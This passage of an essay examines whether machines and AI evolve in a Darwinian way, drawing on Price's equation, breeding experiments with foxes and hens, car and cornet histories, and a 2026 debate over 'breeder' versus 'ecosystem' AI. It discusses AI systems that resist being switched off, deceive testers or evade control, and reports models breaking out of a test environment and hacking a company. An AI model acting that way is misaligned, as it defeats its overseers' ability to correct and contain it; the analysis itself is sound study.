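Here z is a measurable trait of each design, w is the number of successors the design leaves, and a bar means an average. The left-hand side is the change in the average trait from one generation to the next. Cov(w, z), the covariance, is positive when designs with more of the trait leave more successors, and zero when the two are unrelated. Δz is the difference in the trait between a design and its successors, and E means the average over the original designs. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second is the effect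 of changes between a design and its successors, including redesign.

Suppose (the numbers are invented) that three laptops with battery lives of 10, 12 and 14 hours leave 1, 2 and 3 successors, and that engineers add 3 hours to each successor. The six successors last 13, 15, 15, 17, 17 and 17 hours. Their average is 15.67 hours, up from 12, a rise of 3.67. The equation divides the rise as follows:

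- **Selection.** Multiplying each battery life by its number of successors gives 10, 24 and 42, which average 25.33. Subtracting the average battery life times the average number of successors, 12 × 2 = 24, leaves a covariance of 1.33. Dividing by the average of 2 successors gives 0.67 hours.
- **Redesign.** Every successor gains 3 hours, so the second term is 3.

Selection accounts for less than a fifth of the improvement in this example. If buyers had ignored battery life and each design had left two successors, the average would still have risen by 3 hours.

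The second term also includes the effect of poor copying. Suppose the engineers add nothing, and each successor keeps only half of its parent's difference from the 12-hour average. The successors of the 14-hour laptop last 13 hours, and the successor of the 10-hour laptop lasts 11. Selection still adds 0.67 hours, but poor copying subtracts 0.33. If successors inherit none of the difference, poor copying cancels the whole 0.67 and the average stays at 12.

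The equation is an accounting identity. It holds for any population whose members can be matched with their predecessors, so applying it to laptops does not show that laptops evolve as animals do. How it divides change between selection and redesign also depends on what the population includes. Engineers may build a hundred prototypes and scrap all but three. The scrapping counts as selection if the population includes prototypes, and as redesign if it includes only products on sale. Buyers may also influence both terms, because engineers may have worked on the battery after seeing long-lasting laptops sell well the year before.

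Hardly anyone has applied the equation to real data. Nettle (2017) observed in *Hanging On To The Edges* that the idea of culture as a Darwinian process had been around for about forty years, yet social science journals were not full of calculations of cultural fitness.

### Stronger and weaker cases of natural selection

Godfrey-Smith offered a way to compare populations without such calculations. In *Darwinian Populations and Natural Selection* (2009), he distinguished paradigmatic cases, in which selection can build complex adaptations, from marginal ones, which meet the minimal conditions but little more. Boudry and Friederich explain that a population can be marginal in several ways. For example, empires grow at different rates but don't clearly reproduce, while most computer viruses reproduce but don't vary.

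Two of Godfrey-Smith's criteria for a paradigmatic population are that success depends more on an individual's own characteristics than on luck, and that a small change in those characteristics usually makes a small difference to success. Technology often fails the second criterion. Moving one wire can stop a radio from working, so a designer who knew nothing about radios and changed them one wire at a time would make little progress.

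The table compares organisms, cars and AI models on four more features that matter in Boudry and Friederich's argument. They discuss technology mainly through AI and aircraft, so the entries for cars extend their reasoning.

| | Organisms | Cars | AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying fidelity | Very high, with occasional mutations | High within a model, looser from one model to the next | Practically exact for copies of a model, looser from one version to the next |
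| Size of steps | Mostly small | Small in yearly updates, large in new designs | Small in updates, large when developers start afresh |
| Borrowing across lineages | Rare in most animals, common in bacteria | Common | Common |
| Foresight | None | Considerable | Considerable, though developers cannot fully predict the result |

Accurate copying helps natural selection only if something also produces variation. Cells with a nucleus, such as those of animals and plants, generally make no more than one error for every ten billion base pairs of DNA they copy, and these rare errors supply variation for evolution. A computer can copy a trained AI model without any error, but the copies are then identical and selection has nothing to act on. Variation arises when developers train or redesign models.

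Dan Hendrycks, an AI safety researcher, argued in 2023 that AI systems will satisfy Lewontin's conditions. *Evolutionary Pressures*, part of an online textbook on AI safety, gives the reasons: developers build different models for different customers, carry desirable behaviour over into later models, and copy the useful ones more. Boudry and Friederich accept this but object that it leaves open how Darwinian the process will be. Hendrycks did not make clear, for instance, whether mutations would come from copying errors or from designers, or whether they would be small or large. The answer may depend on how a model is made. Adapting an existing model with a little extra training slightly alters the parent's internal settings, which resembles biological descent, whereas a developer who trains a new model from scratch reuses methods and lessons but none of those settings.

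Borrowing weakens selection between lineages. If every rival copies a company's improvement within months, the products no longer differ in that respect, and the covariance in Price's equation shrinks towards zero. But the improvement has spread very quickly, so someone who counts features instead of products will see strong selection in the same events. How Darwinian technology appears therefore depends partly on the choice of unit.

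Boudry and Friederich regard foresight as the most important difference. Aircraft designers have used trial and error, but they also understand aerodynamics, so they can predict the effects of many changes before building anything. They can therefore move directly to a new design without going through a series of intermediate ones that all have to fly. AI models are copied more accurately than organisms, which brings them closer to the ideal case of natural selection, but the foresight used in designing them takes them much further from it. Godfrey-Smith's framework has no formula for weighing such features against each other.

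### A family tree for cornets

Eldredge is best known for proposing, with Stephen Jay Gould, that species stay stable for long periods and change in short bursts. In 2002 he began to wonder whether the cornets on his walls had evolved in a similar way. He recorded 17 features of 36 of them, such as the position of the bell (the flared end), and put the data through the program he used for trilobites, a group of extinct sea animals. The program reconstructs a family tree from features that some members share and others lack. If cornets had evolved as trilobites did, the branches should have split and stayed apart.

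The resulting tree was badly tangled. Barnet and Eldredge describe flat lines from which many instruments emerged at once, a pattern that in biology would mean a burst of new species. *Cornets* (2013), a post on a blog about evolutionary networks, reports that the same features turned up in many lineages because makers could copy an innovation from one line of instruments to another.

Around 1855 the Paris maker Antoine Courtois moved the cornet's bell from the right of the valves to the left, which made the instrument easier to grip. British cornet makers adopted the arrangement almost at once, then used it on their cheaper cornets, which still had an older type of valve. A tree whose branches only divide cannot represent adding a new feature to an older design in this way.

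Eldredge and Ilya Tëmkin therefore published the history of 39 cornets in 2007 as a network, with links between branches. They used three methods to build two trees and a network from the same data. They then drew the network's cross-links onto one tree and deleted any that no feature in the other tree supported. *Cornets* expresses doubt that anyone else could repeat the procedure. This is a reasonable complaint about the exact shape of the network, but it does not much weaken the case for borrowing, because patents, advertisements and dated instruments provide separate evidence of it.

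A family tree can still be useful when there is some borrowing between its branches. *Does horizontal transmission invalidate cultural phylogenies?* simulated languages that borrowed from one another and then tried to reconstruct their history. At realistic levels of borrowing, the method still recovered the shape of the tree, though it tended to underestimate the dates at which languages split. This supports studying languages as lineages more than it supports studying cornets that way, since in Eldredge's view borrowing was arguably more important than direct descent in the history of manufactured things.

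Cornets also show that one design can replace another without working better. The most popular Victorian design nearly disappeared around 1900. Eldredge found no war, economic slump or advance in manufacturing to explain this, and concluded that buyers in a new century wanted something that looked modern. Instrument makers have since revived the old shape. People can rebuild an extinct machine, unlike an extinct species, as long as a drawing or a specimen survives.

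### The births and deaths of car models

In a larger study, *Competition and extinction explain the evolution of diversity in American automobiles*, Gjesfjeld, Chang and colleagues (2016) used a parts catalogue on eBay to collect data on 3,575 car and truck models that 172 American manufacturers introduced between 1896 and 2014. They treated a model's first year of production as its origin and its last year as its extinction. They then estimated how often models appeared and disappeared, using a statistical method from palaeontology and no family trees.

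The rates at which car models appeared and went extinct both fell about fourfold over the period. The appearance rate changed most clearly in 1933, during the Great Depression, and in 1984, when makers were redesigning cars to meet fuel-efficiency standards. The extinction rate changed in 1935 and in 1960, when the three largest American manufacturers were most dominant. Since the 1980s, slightly more models have disappeared than appeared. At the latest estimated rates, the 135 models in production in 2014 would gain about 14 new ones a year and lose about 16, and a typical model would last eight and a half years.

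Gjesfjeld and colleagues connect the slowdown with dominant designs. Early manufacturers tried many kinds of car, much as cornet makers tried many kinds of valve. Once a few designs dominated the market, radical alternatives became expensive compared with improving models that already sold, and manufacturers competed more on cost.

The study also compared three possible influences on the rates: oil prices, changes in national income and the number of models already on the market, which it used as a measure of competition. The number of models fitted the data far better than the other two. As it rose, fewer new models appeared, as one would expect in a crowded market. But the fitted extinction rate also fell, whereas crowding should eliminate models faster. The number of models may partly stand in for other changes as the industry matured, so its better fit does not show that competition causes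 the turnover.

The researchers also used the method to forecast the diversity of hybrid and electric cars. Carmakers around the world had introduced 47 such models since 1996, of which 28 were still in production in 2014, and new models were appearing about twice as fast as old ones were discontinued. The team predicted rapid diversification over three to four decades, assuming that competition would eventually limit these models as strongly as it had limited American cars. The prediction depended heavily on that assumption, because the data on hybrid and electric models alone slightly favoured constant rates and showed no sign of a limit.

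The study does not measure heredity, because its method uses only the dates of each model, not which features a car inherited or from which predecessor. A model can also keep its name while almost everything under the bonnet changes. The study is therefore good evidence that products come and go in patterns that the mathematics used for species can describe, but it cannot show how much selection improved the cars.

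### Whether Darwin's principles apply to culture at all

Lewontin did not think that culture evolves, although technology appears to meet his conditions for natural selection. He and the historian Joseph Fracchia argued in *Does Culture Evolve?* (1999) that culture does not come in separate units that people pass on. An essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books, *The Value of W, or, Interdisciplinary Engagements on Culture*, cites their example of monotheism. It is hard to say where one copy of that idea ends and the next begins. Fracchia and Lewontin also stressed the role of power, since a state can impose a practice on a population whether or not anyone finds it attractive.

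Their point about units is weaker for technology, since anyone can count valves or batteries. But a car contains thousands of parts with separate histories, and the results depend on whether one follows the part, the model or the manufacturer. Gray, Greenhill and Ross reply that researchers can study descent with modification without finding a cultural equivalent of the gene. Darwin developed his theory without knowing how heredity worked.

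The philosopher Kim Sterelny has a related doubt: he thinks that researchers exaggerate the role of copying and that culture has no clear lineages of parents and offspring, as Moore and Tennie (2025) report in *Know-How Copying Is Fundamental to Human Culture*. They reply that human culture depends on people copying one another's know-how. An apprentice cornet maker plainly learns from a master, which is good evidence for their view of copying. Sterelny's point about lineages is harder to answer for a machine like the jet engine, which has many ancestors and no obvious parent.

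The most ambitious defence of the comparison is generalised Darwinism. Hodgson and Knudsen (2006), in *Why we need a generalized Darwinism*, argue that variation, selection and inheritance are indispensable for explaining any complex system of varied, replicating entities, in nature or in society. They see neither human intentions nor the inheritance of acquired characteristics as an obstacle. Every car maker intends to succeed, but most of the 172 in the American study are gone, so a complete history has to include more than intentions to explain which ones lasted and why.

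Fracchia and Lewontin also doubted that general laws could explain particular historical events. The sociologist W. G. Runciman disagreed in his reply, *Culture does evolve*. He holds that evolutionary theory has reconciled explanation by general laws with historical explanation, for cultures as well as species. For example, a biologist can use natural selection to explain why a particular species went extinct without claiming that a law made its extinction inevitable.

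Opponents have also questioned whether companies form the right kind of population for natural selection to act on. Organisational ecology, a branch of sociology, studies how organisations form and fail, grouping them by type, such as breweries or newspapers. Reydon and Scholz concluded that these populations are not Darwinian, because Darwinian populations consist of related individuals, not examples of a fixed type. Dollimore disagrees, arguing that Darwin's principles are general enough to cover organisations.

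Hodgson and Knudsen are right that foresight does not place technology outside Darwin's principles. But those principles are general enough to cover both wild wolves and dogs bred by humans, so we cannot tell what kind of machine will result just from knowing that they apply to machines. Hodgson and Knudsen accept that each field needs explanations of its own, and their title includes the words *and why generalized Darwinism is not enough*. *Underqualified*, their reply to the reviewer Matt Gers, describes his proposal to combine their framework with Godfrey-Smith's and grade different kinds of inheritance. That seems the most useful way forward, because it replaces the dispute over whether to call technological change Darwinian with the question of how Darwinian it is.

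### Whether selection has had enough generations

In *No Evolutions for Corporations or Nanodevices* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on artificial intelligence, accepted that companies compete and go bankrupt but denied that this is enough to produce complex adaptations. Those require cumulative selection, in which each round builds on the results of earlier ones. An eye, for example, depends on many genes that spread one after another. He calculated that a gene that gives its bearers a 3 per cent advantage takes 768 generations to spread through a population, and only then can selection favour another gene that depends on it.

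Natural selection can accumulate improvements only if descendants keep what their ancestors gained. A company may influence the firms that its former employees found, but they do not copy it precisely, and little of the original may remain after a few generations. If each generation keeps half of its parent's advantage, less than a tenth is left after four generations. Yudkowsky compared companies with stars. Long-lived stars are more likely to be visible, but they do not pass on their longevity, so stars will never evolve ways to burn longer.

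On this view, human intelligence produces most of a design. Someone conceives a complicated product or organisation, and its success or failure in the market then adds a little more information. Cars fit this description well. Even if a typical model had lasted only two years, there would have been only about sixty successive models between 1896 and 2014. Blind selection could hardly have produced a petrol engine in that time.

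The objection is weaker against selection among designs that people have already made. The figure of 768 generations is for an advantage of only 3 per cent. The resistant mosquitoes in the earlier example had a tenfold advantage and made up half the population after three generations. A product that customers strongly prefer can take over a market just as quickly. Selection can therefore determine which engines are common even though it did not produce them.

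Yudkowsky also considered nanodevices, hypothetical molecular machines that copy themselves. They could copy their instructions very accurately, and he argued that designers could also prevent evolution by encrypting the instructions so that a single error scrambles the rest. A damaged device would then fail instead of producing a slightly different successor. The devices might also run out of material after a few generations, and cumulative selection needs frequent deaths to make room for new individuals.

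A reader replied beneath the post that serious harm might not require cumulative selection. Suppose someone builds nanodevices that keep copying themselves until a separate circuit stops them. If an error disables that circuit in one device and its descendants inherit the fault, they will keep multiplying after the others have stopped. One heritable error would be enough, without selection having to build anything complicated. Encryption might prevent that error, but only if it protects the part that fails. Ordinary cars do not pose this danger because they do not reproduce, so a car with faulty brakes cannot pass on the fault.

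## Who decides which machines are copied

Cars do not reproduce, so people decide how many of each model to build. People also decide which programs to copy, although copying one costs almost nothing. Critics often reject the comparison with species for this reason, since people who choose which machines multiply can choose harmless ones. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that competition greatly limits this choice, and that the AI systems that spread will tend to be selfish.

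He calls behaviour "selfish" if it helps a system spread at others' expense, whether or not the system intends anything. One of his examples is male lions that kill cubs fathered by other males. The cubs' mother is then ready to mate sooner, so these lions leave more offspring than lions that would care for all cubs.

### From Lewontin's conditions to selfish machines

Hendrycks's argument runs roughly as follows:

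1. **AI systems meet Lewontin's conditions.** Nothing more is needed for natural selection to act on them.
2. **Competition makes people hand over control.** Companies and armed forces adopt the systems that perform best. Managers check the results carefully at first, then check less as months pass without an error.
3. **Some traits that help a system spread are bad for people.** Suppose one system is easy to switch off, while another is so entangled in a firm's daily work that removing it would be expensive. The firm is more likely to switch off the first, so the second is the one that persists. Similarly, a system told not to get caught breaking the law has more options than one told never to break it.
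4. **The usual causes of altruism will not protect humans.** Animals help relatives, and sometimes help others that can return the favour. AI systems are not our kin, and may eventually need nothing from us.
5. **The most influential systems will therefore be selfish.** Some developers may build altruistic systems, but others will build less altruistic ones that outcompete them. Generations could be very short, so this could happen quickly.

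Hendrycks calls this outcome likely, not certain, and suggests ways to prevent it, including regulation and constraints on what AI systems can do.

His evidence for the second step comes from the history of AI. Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that engineers could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing against itself, and its makers could not inspect its reasoning in the same way. This is good evidence that developers will give up transparency for performance, but it isn't evidence of selfishness, because a program can be hard to understand without acting at its users' expense.

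Hendrycks also defines selfishness very broadly. He writes that an AI system that automates a task and leaves someone jobless is often behaving selfishly, even without intent. That definition would also cover the washing machine, which put laundry workers out of work. Showing that AI systems will be selfish in this sense does not show that they will deceive people or resist being switched off.

### Breeding and blind selection

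Boudry and Friederich accept the first step but think Hendrycks then changes what he means by natural selection. Lewontin's conditions can hold even in a population whose breeding humans control completely. But the prediction of selfishness depends on blind selection, in which no one with foresight decides which variants get copied. According to Boudry and Friederich, Hendrycks says in an appendix that he ignored the difference between natural and artificial selection because it has little theoretical importance in biology. They agree that both produce evolution, but the difference matters greatly for predicting which traits will evolve.

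Under domestication, the traits that spread depend on what the breeder wants. Dog breeders, for example, have favoured obedience and low aggression in many breeds, and owners often kill a dog that attacks people or stop it from breeding. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions for natural selection, yet selection has made many of them less selfish. Breeders who wanted fighting dogs selected for aggression and got it.

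Biologists usually define domestication by who controls reproduction. Most house cats choose their own mates, so many biologists consider them only partly domesticated. Boudry and Friederich argue that AI systems are domesticated by this definition because people developed, approved and released both GPT-4 and GPT-5. GPT-4 did not make altered copies of itself that competed until one became GPT-5. Boudry and Friederich add that domesticated AI systems can still be dangerous, since an army could breed them for lethality and remain in full control of their reproduction.

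Their objection shows that selfishness does not follow from Lewontin's conditions, but Hendrycks's example of the system that is expensive to remove still holds. The firm has foresight and controls the decision, yet it keeps the system because removing it costs too much, even though nobody wanted a system that was hard to remove. Human control prevents selfish traits only if people notice them and are willing to pay to remove them.

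Charles Darwin described an intermediate kind of selection in *On the Origin of Species*, which he called unconscious selection. People keep and breed from their best animals and so change the breed without meaning to, whereas in methodical selection a breeder sets out to change it. Darwin's example was two flocks of Leicester sheep, kept by a Mr Buckley and a Mr Burgess, both purely descended from the stock of the breeder Robert Bakewell. After more than fifty years the flocks looked like different varieties, though neither owner had intended this.

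Unconscious selection is only partly blind. Each owner judged which sheep were best, but nobody planned the cumulative result. Much of the disagreement about AI concerns similar cases, in which people make each decision without planning the overall result.

### The clover and the bee

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book* (2022) repeats the objection that computers cannot succeed humans unless they learn to replicate themselves completely without human help. Butler had tried to answer this objection in *Erewhon* by saying that the bumblebee is "a part of the reproductive system of the clover". By the same reasoning, people in factories are part of the reproductive system of machines.

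Butler was right that a population can evolve while depending on another species to reproduce. Clover plants that attract more bees can leave more seed, and their offspring inherit the traits that attracted the bees. But his comparison leaves open how much control the helper has. A bee visits a flower for nectar, without comparing this year's clover with last year's or avoiding a plant because of what its descendants might be like. Breeders can do both, and can also stop breeding the plants altogether.

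Someone who chooses a chatbot because its answers are pleasant resembles the bee. Millions of such choices influence which models a company keeps and builds on, but the users are not trying to shape the next model. The company is closer to the breeder, since it can compare candidates, look for faults and refuse to release a model that people would enjoy using. If it simply releases whichever version users prefer, it gives up that role. It still does the copying, but users' preferences determine which models spread, much as in unconscious selection.

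### Foxes bred for tameness

A long experiment on foxes is good evidence that breeders can select for friendliness. The Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began it in 1959 near Novosibirsk, in Siberia. Lyudmila Trut, who ran it with him and continued it after his death, described the design in a 1999 article in *American Scientist*. They started with 30 males and 100 females, mostly from a fur farm in Estonia. Once a month until each pup was about seven months old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The team then bred only from the friendliest foxes, usually no more than 5 per cent of the males and about 20 per cent of the females. The team did not train the foxes and kept their contact with people brief, so that differences in friendliness would mainly reflect inheritance.

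By the sixth generation, some pups whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. These pups, which Trut's team called the elite, made up 18 per cent of the tenth generation, 35 per cent of the twentieth, and 70 to 80 per cent by the time she wrote. From about 1970 the team also bred a line for aggression towards people, and those foxes became more hostile. The two lines support Boudry and Friederich's view that the result depends on what the breeder selects for.

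The experiment became famous partly because the tame foxes also changed in appearance. Some had white patches, floppy ears or curled tails, as many dogs do, although nobody had selected for these features. Trut reported white star markings on the head in about 12 per cent of the tame foxes, compared with 0.7 per cent of other farmed foxes. Floppy ears were very rare in both groups, at 0.23 per cent of the tame foxes and 0.17 per cent of the others.

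Kathryn Lord and three colleagues challenged this part of the story in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (2020). They traced the founding foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island, Canada, where people had bred foxes since the nineteenth century. Photographs taken there long before Belyaev's experiment show foxes with white patches. Such features can also become common by chance when a population descends from a few animals. Trut and her colleagues rejected the comparison with the Canadian foxes.

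The criticism weakens the claim that tameness caused the other changes. Because Belyaev did not start with wild animals, the experiment also cannot show how quickly a wild fox could become tame. The criticism does not undermine the finding that selection for tameness made farmed foxes tamer. But the breeders tested directly for the trait they wanted, and the foxes could not have known what the test was for. Breeding is less reliable when breeders measure a different trait from the one they want.

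### Hens bred for eggs

William Muir, a geneticist at Purdue University, studied a problem in egg farming. Hens in shared cages peck one another, sometimes fatally, so farmers often trim their beaks. Breeding from the hens that lay the most eggs may not increase total production, because a hen may lay more by keeping her cage mates away from the food.

In an invented example, nine peaceful hens in one cage each lay 200 eggs a year, for a total of 1,800. In another cage, a bully lays 230 and the other eight hens lay 170 each, for a total of 1,590. A breeder who selects the hen that lays the most eggs will pick the bully, while one who selects the cage that produces the most will pick the peaceful hens.

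In an experiment that began in 1982 and was published in 1996, Muir caged White Leghorn hens with the same father together, left their beaks untrimmed, and selected or rejected each family as a group. Annual mortality fell from 68 per cent in the second generation to 8.8 per cent in the third, similar to that of unselected hens caged alone. Eggs per hen housed rose from 91 to 237 a year, mostly because the hens survived longer. Conditions may have differed between years, so selection may not have caused all of this rapid improvement.

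The biologist David Sloan Wilson popularised a starker version of the story, in which Muir also bred from the best layer in each cage, and after several generations only three of the nine hens in a cage survived. Muir and his colleague James Craig published a less direct comparison, between their group-selected hens and a commercial strain that breeders had selected mainly for individual egg production. Many more of the commercial hens died in crowded cages when their beaks were untrimmed. But the two strains also differed in ancestry, so individual selection may not be the only reason.

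#### Correlated response

The white markings on the foxes, if selection for tameness did cause them, and the pecking among the commercial hens are examples of correlated response: a change in a trait that nobody selected, because it is linked to one that somebody did. The same genes may affect both traits, or genes for the two may tend to be inherited together. Animal breeders predict the size of the change with a standard equation:

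CR = i × hx × hy × rG × σy

CR is the change per generation in the unselected trait, y. The selection intensity, i, is how far the chosen parents exceed the average in the selected trait, x, in standard deviations (a measure of spread). Heritability is the share of a trait's variation that parents reliably pass on, and hx and hy are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities. The genetic correlation, rG, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how far inherited differences in the two traits go together. The last term, σy, is the standard deviation of y.

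Suppose (again with invented numbers) that a breeder keeps the best fifth of layers, which gives an i of about 1.4. If both traits have a heritability of 0.25, hx and hy are each 0.5. If rG is 0.4 and an aggression score has a standard deviation of 10 points, aggression rises by 1.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 10 = 1.4 points per generation. If rG is zero, aggression stays the same, and if rG is −0.4, it falls by 1.4 points. The breeder can counteract an increase by also selecting against aggression, but egg production will then usually improve more slowly.

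Nobody has measured these quantities for AI models, and developers do not produce the models by mating them, so the equation cannot forecast how they will change. The same problem can still arise whenever people choose models by a score. If whatever raises the score also makes a model harder to control, choosing the highest-scoring models will reduce people's control over them.

### The exchange of 2026

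In April 2026 the evolutionary biologists Müller and Szathmáry and the AI researcher Steels argued in *Evolvable AI*, published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, that AI faces this problem. They distinguished "breeder" scenarios, in which humans set the selection criteria and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises in open environments without human control. The breeder scenario corresponds to what Boudry and Friederich call domestication. Boudry replied in the same journal, drawing on his essay *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*

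In *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), Boudry argues that everything depends on the selection pressures and on who controls reproduction. Both sides agree that uncontrolled evolution of AI would be dangerous, but they disagree about whether breeding offers much protection.

#### Selecting for intelligence

Farmers have bred animals for milk, meat and wool, none of which helps an animal escape from a farm. Müller, Steels and Szathmáry expect people to select AI systems for cognitive ability, the trait that has allowed humans to control other species. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, a press release from Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, says that breeding made domesticated species more controllable over thousands of years, whereas selection for intelligence will make AI systems better at deceiving people and escaping control.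 In the equation's terms, the claim is that ability and controllability are negatively correlated.

Boudry replied that people have been improving chess computers for decades. The programs now play far better than any grandmaster and are no harder to control. He concluded that a desire for dominance does not come with greater ability.

The chess example is good evidence that a machine can excel in one domain without having a motive to resist control. It is weaker evidence that capable machines can be controlled, because chess skill doesn't help a machine deceive a supervisor or break into a computer. Developers select general-purpose systems for their ability to write software and work independently, which could help a system evade control if it ever acted against its users. Whether such systems have motives of their own is a separate question.

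Boudry also cited Will Rinehart's observation that models have scored better on tests of alignment, meaning how well their behaviour fits what people intend. This is some evidence against a strong negative correlation. But companies have been selecting for both ability and good scores on these tests, so the trend does not show what selecting for ability alone would do. The strength of this evidence also depends on how well the tests predict behaviour outside them.

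#### Many breeders

Müller and his colleagues also object that Boudry and Friederich assume centralised control. Some companies publish their models' weights (the numerical settings learned in training), so anyone can copy and modify the models. A company may select for docility, but users may then select for offensive capability or for evading filters. Müller and his colleagues write that this looks "less like husbandry and more like ecology".

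Boudry answered that this is how domestication usually worked. Thousands of people produced medieval crops and dog breeds without a central programme, often unconsciously. He thinks having many breeders with different preferences makes it less likely that AI systems will all become selfish, just as dogs have evolved in many directions. If criminals breed a model for hacking, the harm comes from their intentions, not from blind evolution.

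He is right that having many selectors does not make selection blind. But their varied preferences protect less against a trait that helps a machine under nearly all of them, such as being hard to remove. Mistakes are also hard to undo when there are many breeders. A dog breeder can stop breeding a dangerous line but cannot make other breeders stop, and a company cannot recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Whether criminals or blind evolution gave such a model its harmful trait matters little to the people it harms.

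Müller and his colleagues asked who was controlling whom when people bred sugar beet for more sucrose, and the exchange became partly a dispute about words. Boudry compared the question to saying that poodle genes manipulate people by making poodles fluffy. His objection is fair, because people selected both traits for their own reasons and calling this manipulation explains nothing more. But people can choose things that harm them, as Boudry acknowledges with cigarettes.

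#### What breeders can see

In *Reply to Boudry* (July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argued that breeding has another weakness. People will have to judge complex AI systems by their outward behaviour, or "phenotype", and tests can easily miss rare but catastrophic failures. They added that the trade-off between usefulness and controllability makes the risk worse.

In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry replied that this was true of all breeding until recently. People bred dogs for millennia without knowing anything about genes. He and Friederich had already conceded that breeding this way has risks, since breeders have sometimes produced poisonous potatoes by accidentally reactivating a dormant gene.

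The comparison with dogs is less reassuring when failures are rare and a system is widely used. A dog breeder may also miss a rare fault, but one dog cannot repeat it in thousands of homes at once, as a model can. Suppose a model does something dangerous in one conversation in 100,000. A test of 1,000 conversations will miss the fault 99 times in 100. If the model then holds a million conversations a day, the fault will appear about ten times a day.

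A selfish trait can also spread under full human control if developers' tests remove it more slowly than its advantage spreads it. Suppose (with invented numbers) that being hard to switch off gives a model 20 per cent more successors than its rivals, and that developers detect and discard some of the models with this trait in each generation. If they catch 30 per cent, these models leave 1.2 × 0.7 = 0.84 successors for every one that other models leave, and the trait dies out even though the tests miss most of the models that have it. If they catch 10 per cent, the figure is 1.08, and the trait spreads from one model in a hundred to half of all models in about sixty generations.

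Deception would make these tests less reliable. Boudry and Friederich considered a system that works out what its developers are selecting for and hides its selfish aims. They objected that this explanation of selfishness is circular, since a system must already be selfish to have a reason to hide. For the explanation to be Darwinian, the deception would also have to grow over many generations without developers selecting against it.

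This is a good answer to the claim that selection explains where such a schemer came from, but it does not cover models that pass a test by luck. If two models have the same fault and one happens to behave well in the situations developers test, that model survives, even if it is not trying to hide anything. Repeated testing can then favour faults that the tests do not detect.

Müller and his colleagues think deception could give AI systems leverage over humans, whether it arises through evolution or training. Boudry argued that when current language models deceive, they are merely continuing stories in which deception makes sense, since their chances of being copied don't depend on deceiving anyone once they are in use. He had also pointed out that companies retrain models that deceive. This retraining selects only against deception that the companies detect.

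In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. A reader commenting on *What Does AI Want?* argued that this undermined Boudry's distinction between domesticated and feral AI. The incident was a serious failure to control what the models did, but it is not evidence that OpenAI had lost control of which models it trained and released. Similarly, an owner may still control whether a dog breeds even after it has escaped and bitten someone.

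#### Caution and thresholds

Müller and colleagues based much of their reply on the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible harm. They argued that because some experts think AI could lead to societal collapse, regulators should prepare for the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion.

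Boudry objected that the principle doesn't account for the harm of going without a technology. In his view, excessive caution about nuclear power led to tens of thousands of early deaths from fossil fuel pollution. But he accepted that catastrophic and irreversible risks may deserve special treatment, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AI agents. The two sides therefore disagree less about policy than about how likely the danger is.

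The HUN-REN release goes further and recommends "absolute and complete" centralised human control of AI reproduction, because any gap would favour systems able to exploit it. *Robot Evolution* (2021) proposed a similar arrangement for physical robots, with a central reproduction facility that could be shut down. Software is harder to restrict, since copying it requires only a computer with enough capacity.

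Any such rule would also need a way to tell when breeders are losing control. In a letter in PNAS, *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) argued that regulators will find it hard to use the distinction between breeder and ecosystem scenarios without measurable thresholds. They proposed assessing the whole system around a model for its ability to evolve, in addition to testing the model. This fits animal domestication, where control of reproduction is a matter of degree.

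### Whether evolution is the right language

Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist who works on AI ethics, dislikes describing AI and other engineered systems with biological metaphors such as evolution. In *Engineering and Responsibility*, a short reply to talk of "human-AI co-evolution", she wrote that engineering gives people a different kind of responsibility than they have towards true evolution. She would say much the same about AI's effects on human genes, because people are aware of what they are doing.

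Her objection is strongest against claims such as Moravec's that progress is inflicted on people. If a company saw signs of deception in a model and released it anyway, the event could be described as "selection favoured a deceptive model". That description leaves out the company and its decision, which a regulator would need to know about. Describing the process as domestication is better in this respect, because every breeding programme has a breeder whom others can hold responsible.

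Engineers can accept that responsibility and still use evolutionary ideas. A breeder who chooses hens only by their individual egg counts is responsible for the pecking that results, and she can prevent it more easily if she knows that selecting for one trait can change others.

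## Whether displacement needs a drive to survive

Many critics think the comparison between technology and species fails because tools do not struggle to survive. A hunted deer runs for its life, but a car in a scrapyard does nothing to avoid the crusher. These critics conclude that nothing in a tool could set it against humans.

*Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 Scientific American essay by the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and the AI researcher Yann LeCun, argues that people confuse intelligence with the drive to dominate. The confusion is natural because intelligence helped our primate ancestors gain rank and leave offspring. But intelligence is only a means of reaching goals, just as horns can help an animal win a fight without giving it the urge to start one. Animals' goals came from natural selection. AI systems never went through that process, so Zador and LeCun conclude that they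 had no need to develop a survival instinct.

Zador and LeCun used elephants as one example. Female Asian elephants are among the most intelligent animals and live in close groups without a clear hierarchy, whereas males often fight for dominance because only the strongest can mate. Zador and LeCun concluded that seeking dominance has more to do with testosterone than with intelligence. The example supports their claim about dominance better than their claim about survival, since female elephants also try to stay alive.

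AI systems do undergo selection, because developers constantly keep some versions and discard others. Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, accepts this but argues that it is the wrong kind of selection to produce a survival drive. In nature, whole organisms live or die. Every living animal's ancestors all survived long enough to reproduce, so selection has shaped all its abilities around survival and reproduction.

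In AI development, by contrast, selection acts on a model's weights and on the procedures for training them. A training program adjusts the weights in small steps that usually reduce the model's errors on some task. Nothing in this process measures whether the system continues to exist. When an intermediate version performs badly, the program uses its errors to work out how to adjust the weights next, so the version doesn't die as a failed organism would.

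Drexler adds that it is often unclear what an AI system would preserve if it tried to preserve itself. One application may use dozens of models for a few seconds each, and thousands of copies of a model may share updates based on what each copy has encountered. Knowledge carries over from one version to the next without any individual system having to persist.

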